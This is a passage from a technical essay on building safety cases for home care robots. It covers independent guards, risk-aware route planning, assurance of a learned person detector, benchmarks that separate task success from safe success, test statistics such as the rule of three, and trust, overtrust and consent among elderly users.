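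The written rules and the training work through the model, so they can make errors rarer but can't limit what happens when the model fails to follow a rule. Separate checks can set that limit if they don't rely on the same model's perception of the scene. The safety case should therefore treat rules and training as ways to reduce how often those checks have to act.

For "take this away", the example robot could have these limits, with illustrative figures:

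- The motor controllers cap speed and force, whatever the policy requests.
- The gripper lets go if the load exceeds 1 kg, the most that the top claim allows.
- The robot keeps its gripper at least 30 cm from the walking frame, which it recognises by printed markers on each side.
- After two failed grasps, or if it can't tell which object she means after asking once, the robot backs away and messages the carer.

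The speed cap is the strongest of these because it works even if the robot recognises nothing. The load limit is also simple, but it only stops the robot from lifting a 2.5 kg frame, not from pushing it out of reach, and a frame with wheels takes very little force to move. The markers prevent this as long as the camera can see them, so they would stop working if a coat were thrown over the frame.

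The last limit uses fixed triggers because models are unreliable at deciding when to hand over. In the *EmbodiSafety* sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 22.2% of recoverable failures to a person. It also missed 9.4% of the cases that needed a person, usually by attempting a recovery or carrying on. A count of failed grasps is cruder, but a tester can check it in an afternoon. When the woman is alone, the robot may have to wait up to 15 minutes for someone to take over, so it must first reach a state that is safe for that long.

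Limits that depend on detecting people are harder to rate. Jindal and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, write that closing the gaps in their results would make it possible to meet the industrial standards that grade the reliability of safety functions. This suggests that those standards have not yet been met, so a developer shouldn't treat such a model's detection of people as a safety-rated function.

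### Choosing a route: the York planner

Suppose the robot now has the plate and must get to the kitchen. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the University of York's planner, which weighs the length of a route against its risk. The planner represents the home as a network of points joined by legs. Each leg has a length and three probabilities: that the robot gets through, that it is held up and stays where it is, and that it fails in a way that ends the job.

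The planner finds the shortest route and the route most likely to succeed. The robot's chance of completing a route is the product of its chances of completing each leg. In an invented example, a 4 m route past the armchair has two legs with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, so the robot completes it 88% of the time. A 9 m route through the hall has three legs with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, so the robot completes it 96% of the time.

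PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then checks both routes. It builds a mathematical model of the robot's possible states and calculates the probability that the robot eventually arrives, rather than estimating it from sample runs. The calculation includes retries, since a robot that is held up can try again. If a leg has a 95% chance of success, a 4% chance of a hold-up and a 1% chance of failure, the robot eventually completes it with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%. The planner picks the route with the higher probability of arrival.

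The planner predicts that a person will take the shortest path to their destination, and it raises the risk it assigns to any leg they might share with the robot. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' examples, this cut the probability for the robot's original route from 97% to 40%, and the planner switched to another route, whose probability was about 96%.

One study simulated a robot's patrol through a five-room home 25,000 times at each of 11 levels of human unpredictability. The robot completed 99.82% of patrols when the person was fully predictable and 88.54% when the person was as unpredictable as the simulation allowed. Waiting too long also counted as a failure, so these figures don't show how often the robot came too close to someone. Even with a fully predictable person, the robot had to ask them to move in about 45% of patrols, which would be a heavy burden for someone with a walking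 frame.

The York team later tested the planner in a home-like setting on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which moved between rooms and fetched objects for simple meal preparation. Stefanakos reports that the robot operated safely even when people left their predicted paths, because its onboard sensors, the last protection, still prevented collisions. The planner mainly avoids conflicts and delays.

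Model checking gives a reliable answer about the model, but the developer has to supply the probabilities. If the true chance of getting past the armchair is 0.70 rather than 0.90, PRISM will produce a precise but wrong answer. The safety case therefore needs records from the woman's own home to support these probabilities, and they need updating when she moves the furniture or starts to walk differently.

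### Rules that change with the context

The York planner chooses where to drive, while Wu and colleagues' system adjusts how a robot's arm moves near a person. Engineers write the system's hard rules in advance, such as the minimum distance between the robot and a person. A language model writes the soft rules to suit the situation. For example, if someone is watching television while the robot feeds them, a soft rule keeps the arm out of their line of sight.

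Many times a second, the guard looks for joint speeds u that make this sum as small as possible:

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

Here u_cmd is the set of speeds the skill requested, and sᵢ is how much the robot relaxes soft rule i. The guard therefore changes the requested movement as little as it can and breaks soft rules only when it has to. Hard rules have no such term, so the guard can't relax them. If no speeds satisfy every hard rule, the calculation has no solution, so the developer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

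In simulation, the robot satisfied all its rules 96.1% of the time when feeding someone watching television, but only 75.2% when bathing someone in a bathtub chair and 65.9% when bathing someone in bed. Replacing the vision system with perfect information raised the bed-bathing figure only to 73.5%, so better vision alone wouldn't solve the problem. A safety case would need separate figures for the hard rules, because these figures also include soft rules, and breaking a soft rule can be harmless, as when the robot blocks the person's view of the television.

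Even with a perfect description of the scene, the language model also missed between 5% and 11% of the rules that human annotators considered valid. The guard can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given, so the hard rules should cover anything that could injure the woman.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system on real robot arms, with five participants in each scenario. In the dining scenarios, participants rated the robot as safer and its behaviour as more appropriate when the rules were on. In the cooking scenario, the robot held a knife and turned the blade away when someone approached. The team did not run this task without the rules, for safety reasons, so there is no comparison. The participants were aged 20 to 26, and their ratings measured how safe they felt. The trial is encouraging evidence that the method works on real robots, but it provides very little evidence of how the method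 would work for an 84-year-old who can't easily lean out of the way.

### AMLAS: arguing for one learned component

All of these guards depend on information about where people are, which usually comes from a learned detector. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, is a procedure for building the safety argument for such a component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and the developer may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

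The table applies it to the example robot's person detector. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developer does | For the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides what the whole system needs from the component, and where | It slows the base when a person is ahead in the living room, kitchen or hall; a separate laser scanner triggers the stop |
| 2. Requirements | Turns that need into measurable performance, including in difficult conditions | It misses at most 1 approach in 1,000, including by lamplight, under a blanket and when she is bent over her frame |
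| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data, and sets some aside for verification | Images come from the robot's own camera height and include people over 80, people with frames and people lying on the floor |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them, chooses one and records why | The team picks the model that misses fewer people, although it also slows for coats on chairs |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers use data that the training team has not seen | Testers report each condition separately, because a good average could hide poor results for people on the floor |
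| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in the robot and monitors it in use | The robot logs every time the scanner finds an obstacle where the detector found nobody |

Stage 2 counts approaches rather than images because the miss rate per image does not show how often the robot would fail to detect the woman in time. The robot must start to react when she is 0.81 m away. If they are closing at 1.1 m/s and the detector should first detect her at 1.3 m, it has about 0.45 s, or four images at ten per second. Suppose it misses her in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss her in all four only once in 160,000 approaches. But a blanket that hides her in one image also hides her in the next three, so the true figure could be close to one in 20.

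Even if the detector meets this requirement, it can't support the top claim alone. If the woman and the robot approach each other ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, a detector that misses 1 approach in 1,000 will miss her between three and four times a year. The top claim allows less than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an injury that needs hospital treatment. To stay within that limit, no more than about one miss in 3,650 could lead to such an injury, even if nothing else ever hurt her. A safety-rated laser scanner near the floor makes this much more plausible, since it can stop the robot without recognising that the obstacle is a person. It would not detect a person's arm reaching out above it, so the limits on the robot's own arm still matter.

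AMLAS works best for a component with a narrow job and training data that the developer controls. A person detector can fit that description, but a large vision-language-action model usually doesn't. Another company may have trained it on data that the robot's developer has never seen, in which case the developer can't complete the third stage as written. It is also hard to turn "choose a suitable action" into a measurable requirement. The practical course is to assign as many safety requirements as possible to the guard and other simple components instead of the policy. Some will remain with the policy, because a speed cap or laser scanner can't determine whether the woman will need the object she has asked the robot to take away.

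## Testing: why completing the task does not show safety

Suppose the developer runs 100 test wipes with the example robot. The pad travels from elbow to wrist in 90 of them, so the task success rate is 90%. But in 10 of those 90, the pad presses too hard or comes down before the arm is at rest. These 10 trials are unsafe successes, because the robot reaches the goal but breaks a safety condition. The safe success rate is therefore 80%. If four of the 10 failed wipes also break a condition, 14 of the 100 trials are unsafe.

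A developer who reports only the 90% completion rate has said little about safety. Checking that the robot reached its goal doesn't cover how it got there or what happens afterwards. Injuries are too rare to appear in a few hundred trials, and the trials seldom involve people and homes like those in the claim.

### Reaching the goal with too much force

The published test closest to the wiping task is a simulation of bed bathing. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) modelled a person lying on a nursing bed, with soft tissue over a jointed skeleton and limbs that move when the robot pushes them. The robot had to touch and scrub the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, and also push the forearm. The team tested each control method from 20 starting positions per task, for a total of 140 runs across the seven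 tasks.

To make the simulated soft tissue realistic, the team pushed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin and recorded the force at each depth. They then adjusted the simulation until its force curves matched the recorded ones. For each body site they set a force gate, the highest peak force they would accept, at 35% of the pain threshold from the Magdeburg tests. This gave 35 N for the forearm and upper arm and 21 N for the abdomen.

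The best method used a state machine, a program that steps through scripted motions, and a language model that chose among those motions. It completed the task in 102 of its 140 runs (72.9%). The robot touched the correct part of the body in all 102, but in 23 of them, more than a fifth, it used more force than the force check allowed. Only 79 runs (56.4%) completed the task and passed the checks on both contact site and force.

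These figures depend heavily on where the gate is set. The safe success rate was 35.0% with the gate at 20% of the pain threshold, 71.4% at 70%, and 72.1% at the full threshold. Only one successful run exceeded the full threshold, the force at which healthy volunteers begin to feel pain. He and colleagues describe setting the gate at 35% as a conservative choice rather than a calibrated one. Even the strictest of these gates is loose for the woman in the running example, because it allows 20 N on the forearm, five times the 4 N that the spring behind her wiping pad permits.

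The other two methods failed differently. VoxPoser, which uses language and vision models to map where the gripper should go, completed only 39 of 140 runs (27.9%), all within the force gate. Its median peak force was 1.46 N, compared with 19.48 N for the state machine, but it often pushed too weakly to do the task. It reached the forearm in 57 of 60 runs but finished the task in only 20. The third method, π0.5, a vision-language-action model with no training for bathing, completed one run, in which it touched the wrong part of the body.

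The study is good evidence that a force check can overturn many apparent successes, but weaker evidence about real bathing. The team matched the simulation to pushes rather than sliding strokes, and reused the forearm's values for the upper arm. None of the scores measures how hard the robot drags the skin sideways, the force that matters most for the woman's thin forearms.

### Hazards the goal check leaves out

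A robot can also complete a task gently but leave something dangerous behind. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned policies on 97 simulated tasks with household objects. The hazard was present from the start in 27 tasks, arose during the movement in 40, and lay in the final state in 30. In one task, a bottle leaned against a coffee can that the robot had to move onto a plate. If the robot just picks up the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary goal check still records a success because the can is on the plate.

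To catch delayed hazards, the simulator holds the robot still for five seconds after it reaches the goal and checks whether anything slides, tips or falls. An orange released too high above a plate may count as placed and then roll off.

With a plain instruction, the policies completed the task in 33.74% of runs but did so safely in only 9.84%, so 70.84% of the successes were unsafe. In tasks with a final-state hazard, about 84% of successes were unsafe. Warnings in the instruction hardly helped. When the instruction also asked the robot to be safe, 69.98% of successes were unsafe. When the instruction described the specific hazard, 73.16% were unsafe, and the safe success rate fell to 5.91%.

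Luo and colleagues built every task so that the most direct way to finish it was unsafe, and the simulated scenes contained no people, so these figures do not show how often robots would behave unsafely in a home. The scoring seems reliable, since the automatic checks caught about 99% of the violations that human reviewers saw in 240 videos.

Five seconds is too short to reveal some of the harm a care robot can cause. The example robot might hand over a cup perfectly and then park where the woman will trip over the robot on her way to the bathroom. A skin tear under a sleeve may go unnoticed until the carer helps her undress. The developer therefore needs to choose an observation period for each task. After a delivery, a tester could check a minute later for spilled water and for a clear path to the walking frame. After wiping, someone should look at the forearm again the next morning.

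### What the success rate does tell a reviewer

A reviewer cannot assume that the policy with the highest success rate is also the safest. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEVLA-BENCH*, compared success with safety by adding safety rules to existing simulated tests. The rules covered eight kinds of problem, such as contact above 200 N or moving an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 mm. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies, at 81.9%, but ranked sixth for safety.

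That sixth place is uncertain because seven of the nine policies had safe-run rates between 48.9% and 53.1%, and with 900 runs each, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The comparison among five policies that the team tested on the same set of runs is more reliable. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while their safe-run rates stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

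Policies can also rank differently on task success and safety when the hazard is a collision with a person. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has 37 simulated tasks in which an animated person works beside the robot, takes or offers objects, or does part of the job. The most successful learned policy, π0, completed 19% of runs and hit the person in 20.7%. A smaller policy, ACT, completed 10% and hit the person in 10.2%. But the least successful policy, SmolVLA, completed 6% and had the highest collision rate, 21.4%, so collisions did not consistently rise or fall with success.

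Zhou and colleagues also ran two scripted controllers that shared the same motion planner. The one that received the person's position and current activity succeeded in 99% of runs and never hit the person. The one without this information succeeded in 48% of runs and hit the person in 29.9%. Precise control of the arm was not enough without information about where the person was and what they were doing.

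Failed runs deserve as much attention as unsafe successes. Across 18,000 runs, Fan and colleagues found that 58% of failures broke at least one safety rule, compared with 22% of successes. This could be partly because a struggling robot moves more and so has more chances to do harm. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *SAFEMANIP* by counting violations per opportunity, such as each grasp or release. The risk per opportunity was still 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. Failed runs also had more opportunities for violations, because failing policies kept retrying and regrasping. If the example robot needs three attempts to hand over a cup, its gripper may touch the woman's hand three times.

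Some results do link competence with safety. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies in cluttered simulated rooms, and the most successful one also had the fewest collisions. Longer tasks led to more collisions, but the increase came entirely from failed runs. In the tabletop tasks of Huang and colleagues, policies with higher success rates had far fewer violations per opportunity (a correlation of −0.99). In their harder kitchen tasks, the correlation reversed to +0.66, although with only five policies this could be chance.

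A low success rate is a sign that a robot may be unsafe, and making handovers more reliable will probably prevent some injuries. A high success rate is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe. Fifteen of the tabletop policies that Fan and colleagues tested succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs.

### Why a robot that does nothing looks safe

A robot that never leaves its charging dock breaks no safety rule, so a test that counts only violations would give it a perfect score. The same problem affects policies that rarely touch anything. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that policies not trained for their tasks looked safe in 78% to 83% of runs. In the runs where the policy engaged with an object, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

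Counting violations over all runs can also hide an improvement. After further training, π0.5 attempted the task in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Over all runs, the violation rate fell only from about 22% to 18%, because the policy attempted about twice as many tasks.

The opposite error is to treat a robot as safer when it is only doing less. In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues gave one policy a long list of safety instructions. The share of runs with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. A developer who reported only the violation rate could call this a safety improvement.

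A test report should give the task success rate, the safe success rate and the number of violations per attempt. For physical care, it should also give violations per contact, since one wipe may involve several strokes.

### Why a few hundred clean trials prove so little

Suppose the example robot touches people 140 times, the number of runs per method in the bathing study, and injures nobody. The developer wants to know how high the true injury rate could still be.

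If each contact has a probability p of causing an injury, and contacts are independent, the chance of no injury in n contacts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 15% after 20 trials and 6% after 50. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact bounds as 13.9% and 5.8%.

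After 140 contacts without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 2.1% per contact. At 20 contacts a day, a rate that high would mean an injury every two to three days on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 140 contacts are too few to rule out the higher one.

The top claim allows one skin tear in ten years, or one in 73,000 contacts. To support that by counting, the developer would need 3 × 73,000 = 219,000 contacts without a tear, or 30 years of use for one robot. If one tear occurred, the total would rise to about 346,000 contacts. To support the limit on injuries needing hospital treatment, the developer would need 3,000 robot-years without such an injury. The limit on deaths would require 300,000 robot-years without a death.

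A reviewer should check the confidence level behind any failure rate claimed from test runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned policies, uses 90% confidence in its example, where about 45 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence, the same claim requires 59 runs without a failure.

### Contacts that are not independent

A test rig that wiped a manikin's arm every ten seconds would make 219,000 strokes, or 30 years' worth, in about 25 days. These strokes would not provide 30 years of evidence, because the rule of three assumes independent trials and they would all share the same arm, pad, room and software. For example, if the pad catches on loose folds of skin and the manikin has none, even a million strokes won't reveal the problem.

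*Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, each job begins in the state the previous one left behind. Treating jobs as independent would therefore make the results look too certain, so the paper calls for using whole runs as the statistical unit or adjusting for the dependence. Trials in a home are also correlated when a force sensor drifts, because the error affects every stroke until someone recalibrates the sensor.

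Repeated trials with the same person are not independent either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, explains that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the team tested, however many times the robot handled each one. By the same reasoning, support for a claim about new care recipients depends on how many people took part in the trials.

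Thirty women who each used the robot for a year would supply 219,000 contacts. But if one woman in 20 has skin so fragile that the robot would tear it within a week, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 would have such skin. With only ten women, the chance would be 60%. The developer of the example robot makes a claim about one named woman, so the relevance of the trials depends on whether anyone in them had skin, balance and memory like hers.

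### When test rooms and people differ from the claim

Even many independent trials can mislead if they take place in tidy rooms. When Li and colleagues put 6 to 15 extra objects in the robot's way, collision rates rose from 9–15% to 32–45%. Most of the increase came with the first six objects, about as many as a side table might hold. Harder wording in the instructions also lowered success by 6 to 8 percentage points, which matters if an elderly user asks for "the thing for my drink" instead of the cup.

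A robot's success rate can also fall when a person joins the task. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy only in simulated scenes without people, then tested it on a real robot arm. It emptied a bin in 40% of trials when it worked alone and in 13% when a person did part of the job. When a person interrupted by picking up or holding one of the objects, it succeeded in none of 30 trials. Training with simulated people raised the success rate on the shared job from 13% to 33%, but the policy trained for interruptions still failed every time.

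*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to score such trials. A person and a two-armed robot share a table, and a trial succeeds only if the robot completes every step in the right order without colliding with the person or touching anything the person holds. In the experiments, policies trained on demonstrations with a person present generally did better than those trained on robot-only demonstrations, most of all when the person and robot worked side by side.

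Wiping and feeding require the robot to touch the person, so a test of either would need a limit on force instead of "no collision". A larger problem is that each condition had only 20 trials, all with the same human operator. Even with no collisions in 20 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 13.9%. The team tested changes in clothing and body shape separately, but those tests don't cover an 84-year-old who may forget halfway through a wipe that she agreed to it.

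### A better test programme

Since the developer can't count enough injuries, the tests should measure what leads to injuries and deliberately create the dangerous situations. The table gives a test programme for the example robot.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Manikins with force sensors | How hard the robot presses and drags, including in tests too dangerous for people | Whether her skin would tear, or whether she would be frightened |
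| Provoked faults | Whether a safeguard works in a situation on the hazard list | How often the situation arises, or what happens in one that nobody listed |
| Near misses and peak forces | Which version of the robot is gentler, after relatively few trials | The injury rate, unless someone knows how often a near miss becomes an injury |
| Varied bodies and homes | Problems that affect many people or rooms | Problems that affect very few |
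| Simulation checked against reality | Weak points across thousands of scenes, and changes after a software update | Injuries that depend on details the simulation leaves out |

Force sensors need to be fast. In the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, breaches of the force limits typically lasted no more than 0.2 seconds, and on the tabletop they were shorter. A sensor that takes ten readings a second could miss the peak. The manikin's forearm should also record sideways force, and the testers should repeat the strokes with dry, damp and soapy cloths.

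**Provoked faults** greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the woman snatches her arm away in one of every 100 contacts, or 73 times a year. To stay within the limit of 0.1 skin tears a year, the pad may fail to lift away in at most about 0.14% of those cases, assuming every failure tears her skin and nothing else does. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 2,190 provoked snatches without a failure. A rig that runs one every 30 seconds would finish in under a day. In ordinary use, the same number of snatches would take 219,000 contacts.

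This saving depends on the estimate of one snatch in 100, which the carer can check by watching her for a few weeks. The testers should also vary the speed, direction and timing of the snatches, because 2,190 identical snatches would be no more independent than the strokes on the first rig. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend stress tests with blocked views, delays, disturbances and conditions outside the training data. For the wiping task, testers could throw a blanket over the arm, delay the camera images by half a second, or make the force sensor read too low. They should also combine faults, since a blanket and a low reading together may defeat safeguards that work against either fault alone.

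Measuring peak force gives information from every trial, while counting injuries gives almost none until someone gets hurt. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) shows that measures more detailed than pass or fail reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. In the bathing study, a few runs would have been enough to show that the state machine pressed much harder than VoxPoser.

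Averages can still hide dangerous cases. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that one force spike may matter more than many ordinary trials, so the developer should report the highest forces and investigate each one. For driving and fetching, HARP-Bench offers two useful near-miss measures: the closest distance between robot and person, and the share of time they are less than 10 cm apart.

**Testing across varied bodies and homes** can reveal common problems even with small samples. If a problem affects one home in five, a developer who visits 14 homes has a better than 95% chance of encountering it. The visits should include homes with dim rooms, rugs, crowded tables and pets on the floor. To test for differences between bodies, the team can start with manikin arms of varying thickness and stiffness, then run no-contact trials with older volunteers, and only then try gentle wiping with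 a nurse present. These tests will almost certainly miss a problem that affects one person in 1,000.

Simulation is most useful after the developer has compared it with real trials. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces are partly a product of the software. In Peng and colleagues' study, simulated and real results agreed only partly. Robots can also complete a task unsafely outside simulation. In a small pilot by Fan and colleagues on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

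The developer could make 60 wiping strokes on the real manikin and repeat them in simulation with the same arm positions and speeds, then use 40 pairs to adjust the simulation and the other 20 to check it. If the simulation underestimated the peak force by as much as 30% in those 20, a simulated 3 N could mean about 4.3 N in reality, above the pad's 4 N limit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also treats real trials as the gold standard, and includes lighting, backgrounds and object positions in the range of real conditions.

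Even if the robot passes every test, the argument that it stays within the limit of one skin tear in ten years has to rest mainly on the 4 N spring, on evidence that the pad lifts away when she moves, and on what a nurse sees when examining her arm. Records from supervised use can later strengthen or overturn that argument.

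## The relationship layer: trust, consent and the people around the robot

Unlike a manikin, the woman in the running example changes over repeated wipes. She gets used to the robot, becomes afraid of it, or starts leaving things to it, so she no longer behaves like the person its developer planned for. Her daughter and the carer change their habits too.

Suppose a developer programs a robot to stop 0.6 m from a woman who uses a walking frame and hand her a cup. The robot arrives a little abruptly and she steps back, widening the gap to 0.9 m. The robot rolls forward to close the gap, and she steps back again, now out of reach of her frame. The robot has stayed within its limits on speed, force and distance throughout. A test of the robot alone would not reveal this hazard, because it arises from the robot and the woman reacting to each other.

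### Whose walk counts as normal

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, describes a loop in which the robot changes what the person does, and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee concludes that safety "emerges from the relationship" rather than being a fixed property of the machine. Engineers usually handle unpredictable surroundings by narrowing the operating conditions. Lee objects that a home robot loses its purpose if it is safe only around healthy adults in standardised rooms, since homes normally contain frail residents, children, pets and clutter.

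If the person is part of the system, someone has to decide which person. Lee asks whose gait sets the baseline, whose threshold of risk is acceptable, and whose idea of safe judgement goes into the requirements. A standards committee has to make these choices, whether openly or by default. Lee complains that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that decide.

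The choice affects safety even at a doorway. An adult walking at 1.2 m/s covers 1.5 m in 1.25 s, so a developer might have the robot wait 2 s for a person to come through. The woman walks at 0.5 m/s behind her frame and needs 3 s. The robot's scanner will still stop it short of her, but she then has to back up or turn in the doorway. The sensor and brakes worked correctly, but the developer had assumed a faster walker. The same problem arises when the robot has to judge whether a request is reasonable. If it treats a request for a coat at 10 pm as confusion, it is applying someone's built-in assumption about what people should do in the evening.

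Others would limit safety to what an engineer can measure on the machine. Park (2026), in *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids*, wants general principles translated into requirements such as sensor accuracy, response speed and reliable emergency stops. Any laboratory can measure a stopping time, and a manufacturer can't attribute a bad result to the user's mood. Claims about a relationship can be too vague to disprove. According to ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"*, a safety engineer at Agility Robotics told a Seoul conference that humanoids should earn trust through their operating record, starting in workplaces, where employers can control access and train workers.

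Park writes mainly about assembly lines, and we would learn little from a record of trained workers about someone who forgets that the robot is there. But Lee offers an argument rather than a test method or injury data, so it doesn't answer the demand for measurement. The two positions can be combined, because the time from the woman's first flinch to the pad leaving her skin depends on both her and the robot, and a tester can measure it with a camera.

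Researchers have given this layer less attention. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most focused on physical safety. The social and ethical studies indicated that trust and perceived safety also matter.

### When people ignore the robot

A warning reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Care-O-bot, for example, warns its user about an appliance but leaves the user to switch it off. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, call the aim of this design reablement, which means supporting people to do things for themselves. They argue that such a robot's usefulness depends partly on its social credibility, the degree to which it follows the social norms of its surroundings. People find reminders irritating when they come too often, in a mechanical voice or at a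 bad moment, and an irritated person may ignore the robot or turn it off. In a study of speed warnings in cars, drivers wanted to be able to turn off a system that irritated them even though they agreed it would help.

*How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian) tested the idea with 30 people in a four-bedroom house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot experiments. Each participant solved Sudoku puzzles while a wheeled robot interrupted four times. It warned that the oven was on, twice that some power plugs were on, and finally that another robot was overheating in the bedroom. Everyone heard the same warnings, but the robot's manner differed between two groups of 15. For one group it kept a suitable distance, approached from the front with its head up and began with "Excuse me?" For the other it passed too close, interrupted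 from behind with its head down and began with "Hey!"

People tended to respond more to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about plugs, when responses fell overall. Those who stood up for the polite robot almost always dealt with the hazard, while those with the rude robot sometimes got up and then left it alone. The rude robot's group also took longer, on average, to switch off the plugs. Politeness seemed to matter most for hazards that people did not consider very dangerous.

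None of these differences was statistically significant, as Holthaus and colleagues expected with so few people. The rude robot also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its wording and its distance. Participants knew they were free to ignore the robot, and the hazards were staged. Guidance that Menon wrote for the University of York says an experimental study demonstrated the link, but these results alone can't support that claim. The mechanism is still plausible enough to justify simple precautions.

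The York guidance suggests that when a robot's social credibility falls below a "disengagement threshold", the robot should drop or delay minor prompts, approach more slowly or lower its volume, so that people still heed the important alerts. Social credibility can't be measured directly, so the developer needs a substitute, such as the share of the last 20 prompts that the user acted on. The developer must also decide which prompts are minor. The guidance gives an offer of food or drink as an example, but that offer may be the robot's most valuable prompt for someone who drinks too little.

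### When people follow a robot that is wrong

The opposite error is overtrust, which *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues) defines as underestimating the harm that following a robot's recommendation could cause, the chance that the recommendation is faulty, or both.

The best-known experiment appears in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway people had entered through. Everyone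 followed it, even those who had seen it fail earlier. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

In earlier tests in virtual environments, by contrast, people refused to follow a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. Alternatively, volunteers may assume that a university won't let its own robot lead them into a fire.

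Later studies vary the setting. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained itself. Holbrook and colleagues put people in a virtual building with a gunman, where a robot that had already got lost twice steered them away from nearby exits. The team reports that people behaved much as in the physical experiments, but gives no figures. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds, even though its advice was random and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

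In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues studied a situation closer to home care. They showed 176 people a video in which a robot tells its user to take medicine at 4 pm, but the user remembers 5 pm. Of the 166 who chose one of these times, 68% chose the robot's. When the robot explained its records, people were less likely to blame the user's memory (22%, compared with 50% without an explanation), but their choices did not change significantly. The participants, whose average age was 41, were judging a fictional person's memory. People who know their own memory is failing have more reason to defer to the robot and are less likely to catch its mistakes.

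A robot's attentiveness can make overtrust worse. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for coded cubes with a robot dog that was either good or bad at finding them. For half the students, the dog was attentive, following them around and dancing when a search went well. The dog then recommended answers to nine puzzles and got five wrong. Students with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as students with a competent one. Students whose dog was incompetent and aloof copied it less, though that difference was borderline (p = 0.05) and showed much more clearly in their questionnaires.

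A developer who makes the robot more polite so that people heed its warnings should therefore retest whether they also follow its mistakes. Trust also depends on the type of mistake. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online betting experiment in which a robot that dropped things or froze lost more perceived reliability than one that chose the wrong object or place. Viewers mistook some of the wrong choices for successes, and a couple of later successes restored their confidence. In the running example, however, choosing the wrong object is the more dangerous mistake, because taking the walking frame instead of the plate could lead to a fall, while a dropped cloth is harmless.

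### Consent that has to be renewed

A woman with early dementia may have agreed to the robot earlier, with her daughter beside her, but that doesn't settle whether she wants it to wipe her arm today, after a bad night. Her understanding and wishes can change from day to day, or within a day.

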